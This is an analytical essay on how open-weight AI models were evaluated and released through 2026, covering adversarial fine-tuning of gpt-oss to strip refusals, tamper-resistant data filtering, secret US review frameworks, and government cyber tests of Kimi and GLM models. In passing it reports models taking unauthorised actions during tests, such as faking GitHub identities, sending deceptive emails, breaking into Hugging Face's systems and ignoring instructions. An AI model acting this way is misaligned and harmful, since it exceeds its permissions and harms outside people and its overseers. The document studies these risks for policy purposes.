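OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in June 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", not for safety reasons (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025)). In July, a few days before the new launch date, he delayed it again without setting another date, because the company needed time for "additional safety tests" and to review high-risk areas (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led the research, said the model "can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it as it retires hosted models (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about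 three weeks later than the July plan.

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, thought this was the wrong test because an attacker would modify the model first. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They then modified the larger version of gpt-oss, which has 117 billion parameters, as that attacker would.

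The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. To make it better at biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including the WMDP questions and laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. They trained a separate copy to hack, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

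OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model that it had already judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. The hacking practice made little difference, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. Many of the failures came from general errors, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

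The second comparison was with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, Chinese open models that anyone could already download. Gpt-oss was slightly ahead on some biology tests, but on most, an existing open model performed at or near its level. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the Chinese models for harm, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

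However, the baseline changed during testing. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1 as its main comparison, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when their developers released them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found that the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI's own follow-up found both competitive with gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss might therefore have added more risk in the spring than it did in August, although the model itself was no safer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem with judging releases only by their marginal risk.

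OpenAI had also filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology, and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* may have worked better because it left almost no material on the subject, while a model can still learn from half the usual amount. This is hard to confirm because, as Casper and colleagues complain, developers rarely publish how much they filtered.

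### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

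Some of these changes made the test harder to pass. OpenAI added training material on faulty laboratory instructions, replaced an outdated virology test and wrote a new test from procedures that scientists had used but never put online. The last change helped rule out that a model had seen the answers on the web.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. It later reported that it could suggest only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and that OpenAI did not ask it whether the weights should be published. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. The only change OpenAI requested was the removal of a reference to an unpublished draft. METR removed it and reported that its conclusions stayed the same.

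METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability, for which it had requested clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The reviewers could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but they could not tell what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI had left the same question open with GPT-2 six years earlier.

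OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model stayed below High, and the company released both sizes of gpt-oss at once under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its procedure was still better than testing refusals alone, because it examined the model that attackers could make while the weights were private. Thinking Machines later did much the same with Inkling.

### More durable methods in 2026

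Research since then has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. GPT-2 shows why this might help. It picked up some French from short quotations in the English web pages it was trained on. A filter that checks whole documents must either let such fragments through or throw out a lot of useful English.

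Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping their models good at biology. Removing individual tokens from the training data left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, knowing about as much medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents left it knowing about as much as one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more easily than an unfiltered one, which eases the worry that a model must understand a danger before it can learn to refuse.

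Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, of the Swiss federal institute EPFL, went further in November with *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

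| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed with suppression as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows with the size of the model, which is promising, and general ability hardly declined. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels, and after filtering alone a single novel's worth was enough. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether much larger models could answer questions on a narrow subject, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small ones predicted medical text in general. With tests this different, "tamper-resistant" has no fixed meaning yet. A developer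 could choose the test on which its model does best, and a government that wanted to require durable safeguards would first have to specify the attack they must withstand.

Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can at most increase the amount of both that an attack requires. They list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open weights, including filtering text in many languages and tracking where models go after release.

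These methods also require developers to choose what to filter or suppress before training starts, whereas they can train a model to refuse requests at the end. A company that trains a model for its own servers without these methods and later wants to publish the weights would have to retrain it to apply them.

### Who paid for this work

AISI gives grants to outside researchers, but it contributed to *Deep Ignorance* mostly through its own staff. The attacks ran on Isambard, a computing cluster that British universities and the national weather service help to maintain. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips on which EleutherAI developed the filters, and a Cambridge fellowship partly supported Kyle O'Brien, who led that work. The paper's acknowledgements list no AISI grant and no total cost. Özcan and colleagues think AI safety institutes should assess systems and define safety thresholds.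 AISI did some of that assessment for *Deep Ignorance*, but the thresholds have yet to be defined.

In the United States, the more visible public effort promotes open models and does not specifically study how to release them. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. On 7 August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative and invited outside contributors to apply. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a regularly updated page, gives no budget for the initiative. It advertises more than $800 million in commitments from partners, but those are for the whole mission, most of which is unrelated to publishing weights. Its news items include a $215 million programme for quantum computers, so the department does publicise funding for individual programmes.

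| Support | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's part in *Deep Ignorance* | Studying how to make released weights safer | Not stated; staff time |
| Genesis Mission | AI for science in general | Over $800 million in partners' commitments |
| Genesis Open Models Initiative | Promoting open models | Not stated |
| Hedlin's proposal, described below | Building open models that meet safety criteria | Tens of billions of dollars |

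More open models would give safety researchers more to study, but only as a side effect. The distinction also matters because science budgets are limited. Darío Gil, the official in charge of the Genesis Mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to it (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### Paying for open models on delivery

Simon Hedlin's article on American open-weight models proposes a way to combine the two purposes. The government would set objective performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open-weight model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Hedlin argues that investors are reluctant to back developers who give their weights away, and that a promised payment would reassure them. He thinks the plan would cost tens of billions of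 dollars.

He also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves. He suggests that closed developers sell the right to distil their models, so that open developers could legally train on the outputs of the best systems.

There is a funding problem behind this. Open-source software depends on programmers who donate their time, but donated time can't supply the hardware and electricity that a large training run needs. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* asks where the money will come from, and adds that if open developers are already copying closed models' outputs, they are relying on the closed companies' spending. Under Hedlin's distillation rights, open developers would at least pay for that use.

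The hardest part of his plan would be writing the safety criteria. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has set risk thresholds specific to open weights. A government could use OpenAI's method and require that a model stay below a stated level after an attack costing a million dollars. But a prize worth billions would give developers a strong reason to train for the test, and WMDP-Bio showed that a model can easily score well for the wrong reasons. Secret tests would be harder to game, and American government testers, who have already examined Kimi models, could run them. But developers would then have to invest without knowing exactly what their models had to pass.

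Payment on delivery also suits open weights poorly, because nobody can recall them once they are published. A developer who is paid on publication has a large financial reason to ignore any doubts about the model. The government could reduce this problem by testing the model before the weights are published and withholding part of the payment for a year or two in case someone finds a cheap way to remove the safeguards, but these conditions would make the promise of payment less attractive to investors.

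A broader objection is that the plan would pay for more capable open models before anyone knows how to protect them. The published evidence for durable filtering comes from models of under 7 billion parameters, and little of it covers hacking. Hedlin answers that Chinese developers will publish strong models anyway, so the United States should offer safer ones. This makes sense for ordinary users, who might choose the safer model if it is as good and as cheap, but an attacker would choose the Chinese one. For the plan to reduce deliberate misuse, Chinese developers would have to adopt the same safeguards. Hedlin wants the United States to share its methods with them, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. But researchers can share methods without a subsidy for models, and EleutherAI, AISI and EPFL have already published theirs.

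The terms would also favour companies that can raise the money for training and wait to be paid. A group like EleutherAI or BigScience would need computing time at the start, which the French state provided for BLOOM.

Finally, a prize for weights alone would leave out the training code and data, which are often what safety researchers need most. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls for truly open-source models for science and society. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, tested the effects of filtering by controlling the training data and training each version from the beginning, which the team could not have done with someone else's finished model. If the government also made payment depend on releasing the training code and a full account of the data, it would get more research for its money, though fewer companies would be likely to accept.

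## Government review of new models in 2026: GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3

When OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, outside reviewers advised the company, but it alone decided whether the model was safe enough. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to offer its next closed model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of customers first. A month later, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before anyone could download it. American officials had much more influence over GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could withdraw at any time, than over Kimi K3, which nobody could recall after its release.

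### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

The administration was worried about hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to selected organisations. In June the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company strengthened their security, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

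On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners before anyone else. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The request came out of conversations with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The earlier action against Anthropic came after customers were already using the models.

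The restriction ended on 9 July, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly, 15 days after Altman's message. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with the company before the launch but mentions no test result or condition that ended the preview. Officials may have been satisfied on a particular point, or they may have decided that two weeks was enough. As with GPT-2, outsiders don't know what finding would have changed the decision.

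OpenAI hosts GPT-5.6, so it can repair the model's safeguards after launch, which matters because testing continues to reveal problems. In July, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so ordinary customers would have been less likely to see such behaviour.

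Approving customers one at a time also gives officials power over commercial competition. A security firm left off the list could fall two weeks behind a rival that was on it, and would have no published criteria on which to base an appeal. Before an August meeting between the White House and AI companies, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it assessed models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), they wanted clear rules instead of temporary instructions that kept changing.

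### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June, three weeks before Altman's message, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing new models. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

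The order, which the government published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days. It would have these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
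3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get access, although news reports often described them as the period before public release. The partners' stage has no fixed length, so the whole process could take longer than a month.

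To help defenders use the delay, the order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and distribute patches. It also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Software flaws can usually be repaired, unlike the fake news that worried OpenAI in 2019, so a delay makes more sense here if these smaller organisations have staff who can install the patches.

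No developer has to take part, and the order expressly rules out using the process to require licences for new models. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot really refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. The events of June support her view, since OpenAI received its request 12 days after the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown that it could restrict a model by other means.

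Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to more than a dozen companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review together, and the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

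Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but the developer would have little time to fix any serious problem they found before the planned launch. The framework would also limit access by the developer's own employees during the review. Nolan points out that earlier proposals often overlooked companies' use of their own unreleased models. One such model was involved in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

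The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers. The order provided no new money for this work.

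The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, made this distinction in Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. A coalition from the left and right also called for its publication, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

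Keeping the framework secret favours large companies. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that companies without a briefing could find it difficult to decide whether to opt in. Developers who aren't allowed to read the framework also can't adopt it as a release norm. The process was less open than NTIA's public consultation in 2024.

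The companies that saw the framework disagree about what should replace it. Gao reports that OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard that overrides state laws. Google favours an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary safety audits. Anthropic wants compulsory testing and would let the government block high-risk models, even though the government had recently taken two of Anthropic's models off the market.

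### The exemption for open weights

The framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exclusion covers open-weight models from American companies. Officials told the industry on 4 August that they might include open models later.

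The administration has not published its reasons, but the exemption fits its 2025 policy of encouraging open models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early restrictions, arguing that open models increase competition and help defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing. That meeting may have influenced the exemption, but the only evidence is its timing.

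The argument about defenders has some recent support. In July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A defender can run such a model without asking its developer for permission or waiting to be added to an approved list.

The exemption also helps companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders. A month's delay and a secure testing site would be a minor burden for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a small laboratory. And if open models usually trail closed ones, a review aimed at the most advanced systems would seldom reveal new dangers in open models.

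The main argument against the exemption is that an open release cannot be undone, so review before publication matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, at least if the model is more capable than other open models.

Nolan adds that the exemption seems to cover the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But removing it would not solve that problem, because the process is voluntary and a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

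Some American open developers dislike the exemption for a different reason. Customers may come to prefer closed models they regard as government-approved, and companies that publish weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Letting them volunteer would address this complaint with little change, since the framework is already voluntary. Small developers would also need help with the testing; otherwise, only companies as large as Meta could afford to volunteer.

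### The joint test of Kimi K3

Governments can test an open-weight model without any framework if its developer offers hosted access first. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its servers on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast.

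The agencies used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for stages along the way, such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

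The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
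| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The closed models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 was clearly behind those models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

Averages can hide rare successes, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. At Kimi K3's rate, an attacker who could afford 20 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Real networks are harder to attack, because failed attempts can set off alarms and the simulation had no active defenders. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems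 on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which public customers face, to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary criminal would therefore find a smaller gap than the tests did, because they would get Kimi K3's full help but would have to get past the safeguards on a closed model.

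The results were also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements let the agencies run only some of their tests. The agencies normally combine results from many tests into a single scale. A 400-point lead on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50 per cent chance, a model 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance. Kimi K3's position came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than other models' positions.

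This was the kind of monitoring NTIA had recommended in 2024, and it gave defenders a few days' notice. But the agencies published no threshold for requesting a delay and had no obvious way to enforce one on a company in Beijing, and Moonshot released the model as scheduled.

### How AISI measures the open-weight lag

In July, before Kimi K3's weights were public, AISI had estimated that open-weight models in general were four to seven months behind closed ones. To measure the gap, it takes a new open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

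The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. They range from problems a data analyst might solve to eight that need at least ten years' experience in security. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, which gives a lag of four months. The upper figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the second comparison as weaker evidence.

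Both figures depend on finding a closed model that performs similarly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. But on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. A model's lag can therefore differ between tests, and a single range for all open models hides some of this variation.

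The open models were also cheaper, which partly made up for their lower capability. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore run V4-Pro about 45 times as often.

The estimate describes the past, and AISI warned in July that it might not hold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured, and no open model had yet matched them. Open developers might have needed much longer than seven months to catch up.

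### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on 23 October and promised to publish the weights on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on new and better-defended simulated networks. The hosted release trailed Mythos 5 by four months and the weights by five, so AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

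Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version of that network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but the results suggest that they are similarly capable. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. It refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to modify it or trick it into helping.

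Neither model could break into the hardest network, although OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. As in the Kimi K3 tests, the networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that success on them doesn't prove a model could break into a well-defended company.

In June, the American government had considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to bar foreigners from using it. Less than five months later, Moonshot was due to publish a model that performed about as well in these tests, and anyone with enough hardware would be able to run it. The restrictions on Mythos 5 were worthwhile if defenders used those months to fix their systems, but they could not keep attackers from getting a similar ability for long. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

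| Model | First outside access | Government's part | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Approved customers, late June | Requested a limited preview and approved each customer | Public hosted access, 9 July |
| Kimi K3 | Public hosted access, 16 July | CAISI and AISI published test results on 23 July | Weights, 27 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public hosted access, 23 October | AISI published test results on 8 December | Weights, November |

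AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights were due, too late to affect the release. For both Kimi models, Moonshot planned to release the weights less than two weeks after opening hosted access. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for a similar period, two weeks, in August. Government testers would need to be ready on the first day to do much in that time.

The newer model also suggests that the July assessment could not have settled whether Kimi K3 was safe to publish. In about three months, Moonshot made the same underlying model much better at hacking. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the agencies tested the two models on different networks. Most attackers don't have Moonshot's data or computing power, but a foreign government might, and it could have tried the same thing once the weights were public.

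### An antitrust safe harbour in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law only if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from it so that they can work together against security threats, including theft of their models and distillation by Chinese companies.

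The Manhattan Institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights too irregularly to plan around. The other main reason is price, because any company with suitable servers can host an open-weight model for customers, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Regular American releases would give these hosting companies an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek.

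The trade has some advantages over Simon Hedlin's plan to pay developers for open models that meet safety criteria. It would need no prize fund, and the companies involved have already trained suitable models. Congress could also withdraw the protection if a company stopped cooperating, whereas a government that has paid for a model would struggle to get its money back.

But a fixed schedule is hard to combine with an evaluation that a model can fail. If a company keeps its antitrust protection when a release is late, it has a reason to let models fail. If it loses the protection, both the company and the evaluators come under pressure to approve a doubtful model. The company could instead be allowed to publish an older or smaller model that passes, but someone would then have to decide whether that model still counted as capable.

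A company could use the lag AISI measured to schedule releases, publishing a model once open rivals had matched it and its release would add little risk. Based on recent figures for hacking, the wait would be four to seven months. However, this would tie American releases to the pace of Chinese ones and leave the moving-baseline problem unsolved.

Smaller open developers might not welcome the arrangement. They would gain little if the largest companies were allowed to cooperate, and they would face regular competition from models those companies gave away.

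### Export controls and bans

The government already has a stronger tool, export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a Lawfare article, that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans. The rule worked immediately because one company controlled all access.

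Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A control needs someone who can be made to obey it, and no company fills that role once the weights are published. Before release the developer does, though an American rule that could bind Meta or Thinking Machines would have little power over Moonshot.

Controls on computing are more promising. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.5 terabytes of memory. Most attackers would have to rent machines that large, and the companies that rent them out can be identified and have a business to protect. Such controls would be less effective against smaller models, including any distilled from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would become less effective each year as hardware improves.

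A second Lawfare article, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026), goes further and considers an outright ban. It examines what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on.

The effect of a ban depends on what it covers. A ban on publishing would stop American developers and leave the field to Chinese ones. Hugging Face could obey a ban on hosting, but people could still share the files through BitTorrent. A ban on use could work for government contractors, as the House chairmen proposed, but would be very hard to enforce against people running the model on their own computers.

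Any of these bans would also affect countries that can't train leading models. Their companies and public services can rent a closed model from abroad or run an open one on their own machines. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June showed a risk of renting, since a decision in Washington cut off every customer at once.

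## GLM-5.3 in 2026: holding back open weights for two weeks

Z.ai, a Chinese company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, eighteen days after Moonshot, also a Chinese developer, published Kimi K3's weights. GLM-5.3 had become much better at hacking than Z.ai expected, so the company held back the weights for more security work and promised to publish them about two weeks later. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for open weights, which uses GLM-5.3 as an example.

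### From launch to download

Z.ai planned to share the model with selected launch partners first and widen access later, Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, security partners used it in controlled environments. But paying customers also seem to have had it from the first day. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on 14 August that anyone with Z.ai's coding subscription, which started at $18 a month, could use the model.

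These accounts are compatible if Z.ai restricted only some of the model's capabilities. It planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users through what it called a "trusted access" programme. Tse and colleagues later wrote that security partners got access first, followed by wider hosted access and then the release of the weights. If that order is correct, the first stage was very short.

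Sources disagree about when the weights appeared. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site on 29 August, reports that Z.ai had announced them the previous evening. The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) also gives 28 August, but the Italian technology company noze, which checked Hugging Face on 2 September, gives 25 August. Z.ai may have created the page on the 25th and opened it on the 28th, but this is a guess. The 28th seems more likely for public access because IT之家 reported the announcement the next day.

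A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out in the same week. Z.ai had already let people try it under the code name Ox Alpha, without revealing who made it. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

### An ability that grew faster than expected

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Z.ai changed only the later training, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces and earns rewards for succeeding. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company increased this training.

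The ability itself was no accident. Z.ai had deliberately given the model practice in finding software flaws. What it had not planned, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, was such a large improvement in exploiting them, meaning turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's own tests show the difference:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
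|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known bug | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: attack flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The model card lists the Mythos 5 figures under Fable 5, which is the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards on.

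GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the closed models on CyberGym, but this is the least alarming of the three tests. In CyberGym, a model is given a known bug and must produce an input that crashes the program, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains. Scores depend heavily on how much information the model gets about the bug. In the paper that introduced the test, an older OpenAI model solved 3.45 per cent of tasks with the least information and 17.12 per cent with the most. Z.ai's notes don't specify how much information GLM-5.3 received. On the two tests of exploitation, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores but remained well behind the closed models.

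Outside testers later confirmed much of this. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

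All of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's later did, so another group with enough skill and computing power could in principle have produced a similar model from GLM-5.2's public weights. The discovery came too late for Z.ai to filter the training data, because the model was already finished.

### The clause for very large hosts

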